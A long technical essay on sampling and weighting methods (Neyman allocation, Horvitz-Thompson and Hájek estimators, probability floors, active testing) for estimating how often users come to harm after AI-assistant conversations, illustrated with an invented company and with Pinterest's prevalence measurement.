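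A company that cares mainly about severity has to grade more conversations, because it wants to interview far more flagged users. To find 1,169 of them, it would have to grade about 58,000 conversations, which would cost £2,900. Either way, the company grades far fewer transcripts, which may also please users who would rather not have their conversations graded.

### When nobody knows the rates yet

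Neyman's formula requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which the company can only learn from follow-ups. Neyman suggested a preliminary inquiry, now usually called a pilot. The company would follow up a small random sample and put the results into the formula. It could also use figures from an earlier survey of a similar population. Neyman warned that adjusting the sample sizes wrongly can give a higher variance than sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. When the quantities of interest are not known in advance, he thought proportional sampling was the best anyone could advise.

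A small pilot can go badly wrong when harm is rare. In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) studies experiments with a treatment group and a control group, where the same formula sets the size of each. He finds that with *n* observations in total, an evenly split pilot of roughly n^(2/3) performs nearly as well in the worst case as a pilot of any other size. For 2,000 follow-ups, this would be about 160, or 80 in each stratum.

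A pilot that follows up 80 ordinary conversations has a 92% chance of finding no harm among them. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would give ordinary conversations no further follow-ups, so the company would unintentionally be following the top-only rule. If the pilot found one harm, the estimated rate would be more than twelve times too high, and the flagged stratum would get about 4% of the remaining budget instead of the optimal 12%.

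Yamin's simulations, based on four real field experiments, suggest that this problem isn't limited to the example. When he used the results of a 30-person pilot directly in the formula, the average loss of precision was infinite in six of nine set-ups, because some pilots left a group empty. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, likewise show that the formula can do worse than an even split after a small pilot. This happens when the groups are about equally variable or when a few outcomes are extreme, which may well be true of severity scores.

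Yamin proposes a more cautious rule, which is to find the range of standard deviations consistent with the pilot for each group and choose the split with the mildest worst case over those ranges. In an experiment with two groups, this means using the midpoint of each range in Neyman's formula. If the company's pilot found 4 harms among 80 flagged conversations and none among 80 ordinary ones, a rough calculation along Yamin's lines would give the flagged stratum about 4% of the remaining follow-ups. That is well below the ideal 12%, but would still cut the variance by about a quarter compared with a lottery of the same size.

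So the company doesn't need very accurate figures if it only wants to count harms. Any number of flagged follow-ups between 100 and 500 gives a standard error within 6% of the best. A guess that harm is somewhere between ten and a hundred times as common after flagged conversations would lead to a sensible split, and after a few months the company could replace the guess with its own results. (It could also change the split as answers arrive within a month, though this brings problems of its own.)

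The company can guard against the worst mistakes by setting a minimum number of follow-ups for each stratum before it looks at any results. A minimum of 500 for ordinary conversations, for example, rules out the accident with the pilot and keeps some check on the classifier even if the severity weights heavily favour flagged conversations. But it doesn't give much assurance. If 500 ordinary follow-ups find no harm, the company can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about 0.6%, which could still mean nearly 5,900 harms among 980,000 conversations.

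### Tests on machine-learning models

Researchers who evaluate AI models have a similar problem, because they can run a model on millions of cases but can have people check only a few. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested several ways of choosing which cases to check, using an image-recognition model whose true accuracy they knew. They predicted how likely the model was to be right about each image and sorted the images into ten strata by that prediction. Then they compared samples drawn from the strata with plain random samples.

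The benefit depended heavily on the dataset. Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as random sampling on a set of everyday images, about five times as efficient on car photographs, and no better on video-game frames, where the predictions hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Proportional allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its size, was never worse than random sampling. Neyman allocation sometimes was, because the researchers had to estimate each stratum's standard deviation from the predictions. On one dataset, it assigned too few checks to the images on which the model seemed most confident, even though its results there varied considerably. A stakes classifier that is confidently wrong about routine-looking questions would cause the same error.

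Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that answers given an 80% chance of being right are right about 80% of the time. Their advice is safe, but it would help the invented company little, because proportional allocation gives the flagged stratum 40 follow-ups and cuts the variance by just 2%.

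Proportional allocation helps little when the outcome is rare in every stratum. It removes only the variance that comes from differences between strata, and for a yes-or-no outcome this share can't exceed the highest rate in any stratum. Since harm follows 5% of flagged conversations, a proportional sample can't cut the variance by more than 5%. Proportional allocation can help greatly when a model is nearly always right in one stratum and usually wrong in another, as may happen with images. When harm is rare everywhere, a company has to sample the riskier conversations more heavily to benefit much from stratification.

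Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, do this in another way. They consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring a deployed model, because estimating the standard deviations would use up too many checks. Instead they give each stratum its proportional share, but within the stratum they draw cases with high risk scores more often and correct for this with weights. One of their tests used a company's private dataset of 342,035 cases, in which the model was wrong 0.44% of the time. With 500 checks, ordinary stratified sampling was 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, sampling by risk score was 4.2 times as efficient, and the combination was 6.3 times as efficient. (A gain of 2.6 from proportional strata probably means that the model was wrong about most cases in at least one of them.)

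With 2,500 checks, however, the combination did no better than sampling by score alone. On a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, apparently because the scores predicted the errors poorly. Adding strata made up for this. Using this method, the invented company would sample the highest-scoring of its 980,000 ordinary conversations more often than the rest. In these tests, though, someone could look up the right answer at once, which a company can't do with follow-ups.

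### When the company can't sort users in advance

Stratified sampling only works if the company knows which stratum a conversation belongs to before it pays for the follow-up, and sometimes it won't. For example, it may want to compare users who could ask someone else for advice with users who relied on the assistant alone, but the transcript may not show which group a user was in.

Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026) use an example to study this case in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*. Researchers want to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. They have $1,000 and two clinics to recruit from. The urban clinic costs $1 per person, but 80% of its patients are active. The rural clinic costs $2 per person, and its share of active patients matches the state's. The researchers don't know whether a patient is active until after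 they measure that patient.

Harding and colleagues find that it is better to measure 424 people at the rural clinic and 152 at the urban clinic than to use only the rural clinic, which gives 500 people in the right proportions. The mixed plan weights the two groups' averages by their known shares of the population. They compare plans by *effective sample size*, the number of perfectly matched people who would give the same precision. This is the total sample divided by a penalty for mismatch, which is the sum over groups of the squared population share divided by the sample share. The mixed plan's effective sample size is about 529, roughly 6% more than the 500 for the rural clinic alone, while the urban clinic alone gives 346. The gain would be larger if the urban clinic were cheaper or its patients more typical.

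An AI company might face the same choice between a cheap survey inside the app, which mostly reaches frequent users, and phone calls, which reach a broader group at a higher price. It could then use the method to decide how much of each to buy. The method relies on the assumption that people in the same group have similar outcomes whichever way the researchers reach them. That may be reasonable for body mass index, but it is less likely to hold for follow-ups, since a user whose resignation ended badly may have stopped opening the app.

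## How do estimates stay unbiased when some interactions are likelier to be chosen?

A company that follows up flagged conversations more often than ordinary ones has too many flagged conversations in its sample, and it has to correct for this before it estimates anything about the whole month. For example, the best split for measuring severity is 1,169 flagged follow-ups and 831 ordinary ones. With that split, the company would find about 59 serious harms on average. Dividing 59 by the 2,000 follow-ups gives a rate of about 3%, roughly 15 times the true rate of 0.2%.

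Inverse-probability weighting keeps estimates unbiased by weighting each followed-up conversation by one divided by its chance of being chosen. The classifier flags the bookkeeper's conversation, so its chance of being chosen is 1,169 in 20,000, or about 5.8%, and its weight is about 17. The question about the filing deadline looks routine, so its chance is 831 in 980,000, or about 0.085%, and its weight is about 1,179.

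*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 giving more weight to observed units of a type that researchers are less likely to observe. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson showed that weighting each observed unit by one over its inclusion probability makes the estimate unbiased.

### Why the weights work

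Each conversation *i* has an inclusion probability πᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which could be 1 for a serious harm and 0 otherwise, or a severity score. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the total outcome is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled conversations.

To prove that it is unbiased, let Wᵢ be 1 if the company draws conversation *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The average of Wᵢ over all possible draws is πᵢ. Summing over the whole month's conversations, the average estimate is

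average of Σ Wᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ (average of Wᵢ) × yᵢ/πᵢ

= Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ

which is the true total. The proof doesn't require the classifier to be any good, and it doesn't require the company to draw conversations independently of one another. It does require the two πᵢ in the second line to cancel, and this can fail in two ways.

The πᵢ on top is the conversation's real chance of being chosen, and the πᵢ underneath is the chance the company uses in its calculation. The two must match for the estimate to be unbiased, so the company has to know the real chance. If a software fault gives conversations in Portuguese half the chance the company believes they have, harms to those users will count for half as much as they should.

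Every conversation also needs an inclusion probability above zero. A conversation with no chance of being drawn adds nothing to any estimate, and no weight on the others can make up for its absence. A company that follows up only flagged conversations therefore gets no valid estimate for the whole month.

(The proof also takes for granted that the company learns the true outcome of every conversation it draws. Users who don't answer, or answer wrongly, break that assumption.)

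An unbiased method can still be far off in a single draw. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) gives an extreme example with ten units, one of which has an inclusion probability of 1 in 100,000. The estimated average is 0.8 if the draw leaves that unit out, but about 10,000 if the draw includes it, because the unit gets a weight of 100,000. The method is right on average only because such a draw is so rare.

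### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Hansen and Hurwitz's estimator is unbiased for the same reason, but it is for a slightly different procedure, in which a researcher makes *n* separate draws and may pick the same unit more than once. If each draw picks unit *i* with probability pᵢ, the estimator of the total is the sum of yᵢ/pᵢ over the draws, divided by *n*.

For the invented company, the two estimators would give nearly the same result. Drawing 2,000 conversations with replacement on the severity split would produce about 35 repeats, almost all of them flagged. To avoid following up twice on the same conversation, the company would draw without replacement and use Horvitz-Thompson.

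Both estimators have a weakness that the ratio estimator, usually named after the statistician Hájek, largely removes. The weights in the sample should add up to 1,000,000, the number of conversations in the month, and they do exactly if the company fixes the number of follow-ups in each stratum. But a company may prefer to decide on each conversation as it ends, by a separate random draw with a 5.8% or 0.085% chance of follow-up. The number of follow-ups then varies from month to month, and so does the sum of the weights, with a standard error of about 34,000. Even if every user were satisfied, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the satisfied share could easily be 103%.

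The Hájek estimator divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the actual sum of the weights:

estimated average = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

If every user is satisfied, the estimate is 100% no matter which interactions are drawn. In the ten-unit example, the very large weight appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the estimate rises only from 0.8 to about 1.

This division introduces a small bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) give an approximate formula for separate random draws in *Worth Weighting?*. The bias is minus the covariance between the outcomes and the weights, divided by the expected sample size, with the weights scaled so that a conversation with an average chance of being chosen has a weight of 1. For the invented company, the bias would be about 1 harm out of 1,980 and about 11 severity points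 out of 10,980. The standard errors are about 1,080 harms and 1,670 points, so the bias hardly matters.

How much precision the company gains from the Hájek estimator depends on the outcome. If 80% of users were satisfied, its variance would be about a fifth of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator's. For the count of serious harms, the two would be almost equally precise, because nearly every outcome is zero and random variation in the number of harmless conversations sampled barely affects the total.

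The company should therefore accept the bias when it estimates the average of something common, such as satisfaction, and when it doesn't control the number of follow-ups. It should be more careful with small samples in which a few conversations that were unlikely to be chosen had extreme outcomes. Miratrix and colleagues point out that this combination can make the covariance, and so the bias, large. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) also note in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that neither the ratio nor the other form has the smaller variance in every case.

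### How many follow-ups is a weighted sample worth?

Unequal weights usually make a sample less informative about things unrelated to the weights. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. The severity split cuts the variance of total severity about 18-fold compared with a lottery, even though its effective sample size is about 865, which would suggest that the company wasted more than half of its 2,000 follow-ups. Harding and colleagues' penalty for mismatch, in their comparison of two clinics, also gives about 865.

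These two results are compatible because Kish's formula uses only the weights. It gives the right answer when the outcome varies equally in both strata, as satisfaction might. In that case, the 831 ordinary follow-ups represent 98% of the traffic, and the 1,169 flagged ones add little precision. But most of the variation in severity is among the flagged conversations, which is why the company sampled them so heavily.

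| Quantity to estimate | Random follow-ups that would be equally precise |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction, if it varies equally in both strata | 865 |
| Number of serious harms | about 1,700 |
| Total severity | about 36,000 |

Elvira and colleagues criticise the formula because its result can never exceed the number of draws, although a well-chosen sample can be far more precise than a random one of the same size. The result also can't fall below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance. They stress that the same weighted sample may be excellent for one question and disastrous for another.

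The measure is still useful when a company wants to answer many questions from the same sample and can't work out how precise each answer is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) makes this point about a version of the formula used in computer simulation. A figure of 865 indicates that the invented company's sample is mediocre for general purposes, but it would be a poor reason to abandon the severity split.

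Weights can make estimates much less precise, so a company may want to leave them out. Miratrix and colleagues found that this is often reasonable in survey experiments, where researchers randomly give people different versions of a question and compare the answers. In the online experiments they examined, weighted and unweighted estimates of the effect were similar, and the unweighted ones were more precise. But leaving out the weights works only if the effect is unrelated to people's chance of being in the sample.

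That is unlikely to hold for an AI company that samples by stakes. Suppose a new version of the assistant halves the harm after flagged conversations and changes nothing else. The true number of harms would fall by 25%, but an unweighted comparison on the severity split would show a 49% fall, because nearly all the harms in the sample come from flagged conversations.

### Limits on the weights

With only two strata, the largest weight is 1,179. Weights can be far larger if the company samples each conversation in proportion to its score. Suppose scores average 0.05 and the question about the filing deadline scores 0.0001, which gives it an inclusion probability of 1 in 250,000. If the company drew it and found that the user had lost a residence permit, that one call would add 250,000 harms to the estimate. Four such conversations in a month would add as much variance as a plain lottery has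 in total.

A probability floor prevents this by giving every conversation a minimum chance, whatever its score. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes one way to set a floor for a system that estimates how many YouTube videos break the site's rules. A fixed share of the sample comes from the ordinary traffic, and the scores guide the rest. If the share is λ, no item's weight can be more than 1/λ times what it would be in a sample drawn entirely from ordinary traffic. Liu suggests setting λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

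If the invented company chose a quarter of its follow-ups uniformly at random, every conversation would have at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being chosen. The weight of the filing question would then drop from 250,000 to just under 2,000.

The floor costs little precision. Applied to the severity split, it would move about 280 follow-ups from flagged to ordinary conversations. The standard error of total severity would rise from 15.2% to 15.8% of the true total, while that of the number of harms would fall from 55% to 47%. Like a minimum number of follow-ups per stratum, the floor also ensures that the company keeps sampling a group in which it has found no harm so far. (But a 1 in 2,000 chance is too low to find many of the severe cases that a classifier misses.)

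The company can also clip the weights after drawing the sample, replacing every weight above some limit with the limit. This makes the estimate less variable but biases it. Suppose the company uses the severity split but clips all weights at 500. Each ordinary harm it finds then counts as 500 instead of 1,179, so the estimated number of harms averages about 1,415 instead of 1,980.

| Estimate of the number of harms | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error, one month | Typical total error, twelve months pooled |
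|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1,980 | 1,082 | 1,082 | 312 |
| Weights clipped at 500 | 1,415 | 473 | 737 | 581 |

(The total error combines the bias and the standard error, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.)

Clipping gives the better estimate for a single month but the worse one over a year, because pooling months reduces the standard error but not the bias. Clipping also understates changes. If a faulty update doubled the harm after ordinary conversations, the number of harms would rise by 980, but the clipped estimate would rise by only about 415. A floor is usually better for a figure that a company plans to track over time, because it limits the weights without biasing the estimate.

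*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* describes a similar trade-off. Its method divides by an expression that gives the random sum of the weights even more influence than the Hájek estimator does. Increasing that influence reduces the variance at first, but eventually pulls every estimate towards zero.

### When each user gets only one call

A company may send each user at most one request a month to avoid annoying them. This changes the inclusion probabilities, because choosing one of a user's conversations rules out the others for that month.

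Suppose someone has ten flagged conversations in a month, each with a 5.8% chance of being drawn. If the company draws more than one of them, it picks one at random and drops the others. The chance that it draws at least one of the ten is 45%, so each conversation has a 4.5% chance of a follow-up, and its weight should be 22 rather than 17. Using 17 would understate the harm to such users by about 23%. Someone who returns to the same crisis ten times may well be at greater risk than someone who asks once, so the error could matter.

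If the company keeps the highest-scoring of a user's drawn conversations instead of a random one, the ten conversations no longer have equal chances of being followed up. The highest-scoring one still has a 5.8% chance. The lowest-scoring one is followed up only if it is drawn and the other nine are not, so its chance is 3.4%. The company can still calculate every chance if it records how many conversations the user had and what rule it used.

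Choosing users first and then one conversation from each may be simpler. If every user has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, a conversation has a weight of 100 if it is the user's only one and 1,000 if it is one of ten. Weights this uneven usually make estimates less precise for the same number of calls, so the company could instead give the user with ten conversations ten times the chance of a call, which would make all the weights equal.

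Under a rest period, such as no second call for a month, a user called in May can't be called in June. If the company left such users out of the estimate, it would exclude disproportionately many people with high-stakes conversations. But before either draw, the user's June conversation did have a chance of being chosen. If she has one flagged conversation each month, that chance is the 94.2% chance that she isn't called in May times the usual 5.8%, or 5.5%. The company should use this 5.5% chance to weight everyone like her whom it does call in June. The estimate is then unbiased, as long as a call in May doesn't change how her June conversation turns out.

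### How Pinterest measures rule-breaking content every day

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system that works on these principles. Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, wants to know what fraction of each day's views went to content that broke a given rule. User reports can't provide this figure, because many people don't report the violating content they see, and some were looking for it.

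The system gives each item a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and scores influence the draw, and the small number ε acts as a floor, so that even an item with a score near zero has some chance. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. In daily use, both exponents are 1. (This sampling weight makes an item more likely to enter the sample, while the weights in the earlier examples correct for that afterwards.)

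Each day, the system then works through four steps:

1. For each item, it draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(*U*)/w. Items with a large sampling weight tend to get a small result.
2. It keeps the items with the smallest results, as many as the day's budget allows. It can do this as items stream past, without storing the full list.
3. A language model checks each sampled item against the written rule.
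4. The system divides each item's views by the item's chance in a single draw. It adds these figures up for the rule-breaking items and divides the result by the same sum over all sampled items. This is a ratio version of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator.

The risk scores only guide the sampling and never serve as labels. An item with a score of 0.95 counts as a violation only if the language model labels it as one. If the scores were used as labels, the estimate would partly reflect the enforcement models' existing predictions and would shift whenever Pinterest changed those models. With both exponents at 1, the view counts cancel in step 4, and each item's weight is proportional to 1/(s + ε). An item with a score of 0.1 therefore counts about nine times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

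Over a year of daily runs at Pinterest, sampling by views and scores together found more violations than sampling by views alone with the same number of checks. The share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

Sampling more violations doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. Dobi and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and 10,000 checks, in which they varied only γ.

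| γ | Violations in the sample | Kish's effective sample size | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | not reported | about 1.9 times the width at γ = 1 |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 4,300 | the reference width |
| 2 | not reported | about 800 | about 15% narrower |
| 4 | 20% | about 100 | 2.9 times as wide |

At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the estimate was less precise than if the system had ignored the scores. An item scored 0.1 then counts roughly 6,600 times as much as one scored 0.9, so a few low-scoring violations dominate the result. The floor ε was one in a million, which keeps the estimate unbiased in principle but is too small to prevent enormous weights. The ratio also became unreliable, with estimates averaging 7.5% too high over 500 repetitions.

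When γ rose from 1 to 2, Kish's effective sample size fell by about four-fifths, but the interval still narrowed. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that finds enough violations, while leaving some margin in the effective sample size.

Liu had derived a rule for how strongly to favor high-scoring interactions. If a score equals the true chance of a violation, the best sampling chance is proportional to the score's square root, which corresponds to γ = 0.5. Pinterest's best results came at higher values of γ, but its simulated scores were not true probabilities. In the invented example, harm is fifty times as common after flagged conversations as after ordinary ones, so a flagged conversation should be about seven times as likely as an ordinary one to get a follow-up. This nearly matches the 247 flagged follow-ups that Neyman's formula gives for counting harms.

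YouTube's system preceded Pinterest's and also used a classifier's score to guide the sampling, while human reviewers decided which videos broke the rules. Liu reports more than three times as many violations in the sample and confidence intervals over 30% narrower.

### What happens when the scores get worse

A classifier trained on last year's conversations may score this year's poorly. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by making the scores of violations and harmless items overlap more, without changing the items themselves. The interval was 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with severely degraded ones. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth throughout, as expected, because the proof of unbiasedness doesn't depend on good scores.

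Kish's effective sample size didn't reveal the problem, and even rose slightly with the worst scores, but the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Pinterest therefore monitors both. When it updates the risk model, it also runs the measurement with the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error.

An unbiased method can still produce an estimate that is far off from a single sample, and the company may not be able to tell. Liu warns that a sample with few violations among low-scoring items makes the estimate look more precise than it is. In one of his examples, with 1,000 checks, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the checks in the low-risk group found no violations. Sampling by score makes such samples more common because it takes checks away from that group. The invented company would find no harm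 among its ordinary follow-ups in about 44% of months under the severity split, compared with about one in six under Neyman's split for counting harms.

For such cases, Liu recommends a stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each stratum before calculating the margin of error. In simulations resembling YouTube's problem, the usual method gave poor intervals until the sample reached about 100,000. The Wilson interval contained the true rate at least as often as intended.

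An AI company with far fewer follow-ups can expect less from this method than Pinterest gets. Pinterest can check 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area because a language model can read an item and decide at once. With that many checks, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate from one week to the next. The invented company has only 2,000 follow-ups a month.

Even so, the company could copy Pinterest's practice of drawing one sample a day and using it for many breakdowns, such as by country or by the age of the content. If the company stored each conversation's inclusion probability, it could estimate harm by topic or language from the same 2,000 follow-ups, though the estimates for small groups would be very imprecise.

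### Using scores within strata

The method that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested at Amazon, stratified importance sampling, draws cases by risk score within proportional strata. It estimates the error rate as

Σⱼ (Nⱼ/N) × (1/nⱼ) × Σ z/(Nⱼq)

where Nⱼ is the number of cases in stratum *j*, *N* is the number in all strata and nⱼ is the number of checks in the stratum. For each checked case, *z* is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and *q* is the chance that a single draw in the stratum picks that case. This amounts to a separate Hansen-Hurwitz estimate for each stratum, combined according to the strata's sizes. It is unbiased if every case that could be an error has a chance above zero.

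Whether the scores help depends on how well they predict errors. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 cases in a stratum are errors. If the scores double the errors' chance of being checked, the variance in that stratum roughly halves, but if they halve that chance, the variance roughly doubles. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro show that the combined method beats ordinary stratified sampling when the average change in variance across strata, weighted by stratum size, is a reduction. The scores can therefore increase the variance in some strata and still help overall.

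They also give a condition for beating sampling by score alone, but their proof holds only if sampling by score would already draw from each stratum in proportion to its size. In that case, adding strata can't make the estimate worse. But sampling by score generally shifts checks towards the strata with more errors, which is often worth doing, and proportional strata undo this shift.

In their experiments, the combined method did best on one dataset but lost to scores alone on another. On data about 30,000 credit-card clients, with 500 checks, it was 1.42 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 1.11 for strata alone and 1.02 for scores alone. On a set of handwritten digits, with 80 checks, it was 2.20 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 3.44 for scores alone. The loss is better established than the gain, because the credit-card results have standard errors of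 0.13 to 0.18 and chance could explain the lead over strata alone.

The invented company could keep Neyman's split between flagged and ordinary conversations and use the scores only within the ordinary stratum. It should not copy the proportional strata, which would leave it with 40 flagged follow-ups. If the top-scoring tenth of ordinary conversations accounted for half of the harm in that stratum, harm would be nine times as common among them as among the rest. By the square-root rule, they should then be three times as likely to get a follow-up. With the split between strata adjusted to match, the variance of the estimated number of harms would fall by another 18%, and the standard error would drop from 40% to 36% of the true total.

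## Can the selection adapt as answers come in?

A company can let early follow-ups guide later ones and still get unbiased estimates, but it has to know each conversation's chance of being selected at every draw, and it can't simply average all the answers at the end. Adapting could help because early calls may reveal what the stakes classifier misses. Suppose a quarter of flagged conversations are about housing, and half of the harm after flagged conversations follows these, but the company doesn't know this at first. With 247 flagged follow-ups a month, it would find about 18 harms in 185 housing calls over three months, and about 18 in 556 other flagged calls.

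This discovery is valuable if the company wants to find harmed users. If it used all 2,000 follow-ups on flagged housing conversations, it would find about 200 serious harms a month, twice as many as if it picked flagged conversations at random. But the discovery would barely improve an estimate of total harms. Even the best use of it would lower the variance of that estimate by only about 1%, because most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary conversations. The company finds only about 21 harms a year in those conversations, so it would be slow to learn where they are concentrated.

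### How adapting biases a plain average

Suppose serious harm follows 20% of conversations about eviction. The company calls one user who asked about it. If she came to no harm, the company moves on to another topic, and if she did, it calls a second user. It then works out the rate of harm from all its eviction calls:

- In 80% of cases, the first user is fine and the estimated rate is 0%.
- In 16%, the first user came to harm and the second didn't, so the estimate is 50%.
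- In 4%, both came to harm, so the estimate is 100%.

The average estimate is 0.16 × 50% + 0.04 × 100% = 12%, below the true 20%. It is too low because a second call can correct a first result that was too high, but never one that was too low. Unequal chances of selection can't be the cause, because the company picked both users at random from the same topic. Adapting can also make the overall figure too high, because the company makes more calls on harmful topics.

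The plain average within a topic is biased because the first call's weight depends on its result. That call makes up the whole average if it went well and only half if it didn't. To avoid this bias, the company can call at least one more user on every topic, whatever the first result, and calculate each round's rate separately. Each round's rate then averages 20%, and so does any weighted average of the two if the company chose the weights beforehand.

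### Weeks of waiting

Follow-ups are too slow for the many adaptive methods that choose one case, get the answer and then choose the next. The company has to choose the bookkeeper's conversation soon after it ends, but it calls her only six weeks later. It would call someone who wrote on 31 January in mid-March. April is therefore the first full month in which the company can use all of January's results to select conversations, and it has to run January, February and March on a rule it chose without any results.

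*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes a way to adapt in stages, which suits such delays. The tester uses one sampling rule for a whole stage, then uses the results to improve the rule for the next. The paper is about testing models on rare classes, where a rule fixed at the start may turn out to be poor.

Adapting in batches also makes bias easier to avoid. The company fixes April's inclusion probabilities before it draws any of April's conversations. If every conversation has some chance of being selected, the usual weights then make April's estimate unbiased, no matter how the company used January's results to set those probabilities.

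### Choosing test cases for a model

Much of the theory of adaptive selection comes from research on estimating a machine-learning model's error rate by checking a few cases from a large pool.

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, set the chances once, before they see any answers. They use the model's own confidence to judge where it is likely to be wrong. If the model gives its answer to a case a probability *c* of being right, and expects an error rate of *R* over the whole pool, they draw the case with a chance proportional to

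√((1 − 2R)(1 − c) + R²)

With an expected error rate of 2%, a case where the model is 50% confident is about seven times as likely to enter the sample as one where it is 99% confident. The same case can enter the sample more than once. The method divides by the sum of the weights, as the Hájek estimator does, so its estimate has a small bias that shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows.

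One test of this method used a spam filter trained on older emails and checked on newer ones. Labels for 70 emails chosen this way gave about the same accuracy as labels for 200 random ones. But the method did worse than random sampling when the classifier was a cruder type that was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer. The sampling rule rarely picked those cases, so it rarely found the mistakes.

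Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, try to solve this with a second model, the surrogate, which can disagree with the model under test and can learn as answers arrive. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate to predict the right answers.
2. Use it to predict how large the tested model's error will be on each remaining case.
3. Draw one case, with a chance proportional to its predicted error.
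4. Obtain the right answer for that case, retrain the surrogate with it and return to step 2.

The method selects hard cases more often, so the results need to be weighted. The usual inclusion probabilities can't be used for this, because a case's overall chance of being sampled depends on what the surrogate would have learned from answers that nobody has obtained.

### Weights that remove the bias

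*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the tester needs to know only the chance each case had of being picked at the time it was drawn. After each draw, the tester can estimate the pool's total by dividing the new outcome by that chance and adding the outcomes already known. Every such estimate is unbiased, whatever the earlier draws were.

Averaging these estimates equally would give early draws too much influence, because their outcomes also appear in all the later sums. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combine them in fixed proportions that even this out. In a pool of *N* cases, if the tester plans *M* draws and picks the case at draw number *m* with chance *q*, its outcome gets the weight

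v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

The estimated average is the sum of the weighted outcomes divided by *M*. If all remaining cases are equally likely to be picked, (N − m + 1)q is 1 and so is the weight. Cases that were more likely to be picked than that get a lower weight. The weights also move towards 1 as the sample covers more of the pool.

A pool of four conversations is small enough to check by hand. A and B were about eviction, and C and D were about recipes. Serious harm followed only A and B, so the true rate is 50%. The company follows up two of the four and picks the first at random. If the first is about eviction, the company gives the other eviction conversation a 50% chance of being picked second and each recipe conversation a 25% chance. If the first is about recipes, it gives each eviction conversation a 40% chance and the other recipe conversation a 20% chance.

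A plain average of the two outcomes comes to 57.5% over all possible draws, because the second pick leans towards eviction. With the weights, the first outcome counts once and the second counts 1/(3q) times:

- If the first pick is about eviction, the average estimate is (1 + 0.5 × 2/3)/2 = 2/3.
- If the first pick is a recipe, the average estimate is (0 + 0.8 × 5/6)/2 = 1/3.

Both starts are equally likely, so the estimates average 50%.

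Every remaining case needs some chance of being picked at every draw, as with fixed inclusion probabilities, so the weights can't correct for a method that always takes the highest-scoring case. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a case at random some fixed share of the time and otherwise following the scores, which is equivalent to a probability floor.

However, an AI company should not copy Kossen and colleagues' rule for setting the chances of selection. They draw in proportion to the predicted error, which would leave no variance if the surrogate predicted every error exactly. A stakes classifier can only separate conversations into a flagged group, where harm follows 5% of them, and the rest, where it follows 0.1%. Drawing in proportion to those rates would make a flagged conversation fifty times as likely to get a follow-up and split the budget into about 1,010 flagged and 990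 ordinary follow-ups. The standard error would then be about 990 harms, no better than the plain lottery's. For rare errors, Sawade and colleagues' formula is close to the square-root rule, which lowers the standard error to 790.

### Active testing on large language models

Retraining a surrogate after every answer takes a lot of computation when the models are large. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that testers can skip this step. They put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update the surrogate after that. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 on classifying short texts, such as film reviews and posts that might contain hate speech, with up to 400 labels. The median squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling, which would need about 47% more labels to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion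 parameters worked well even for a model ten times its size.

A fixed surrogate suits follow-ups better than the original method does, because no draw depends on an earlier answer and a company could choose a whole month's sample at once. Most of the gain in these tests came from a good initial prediction.

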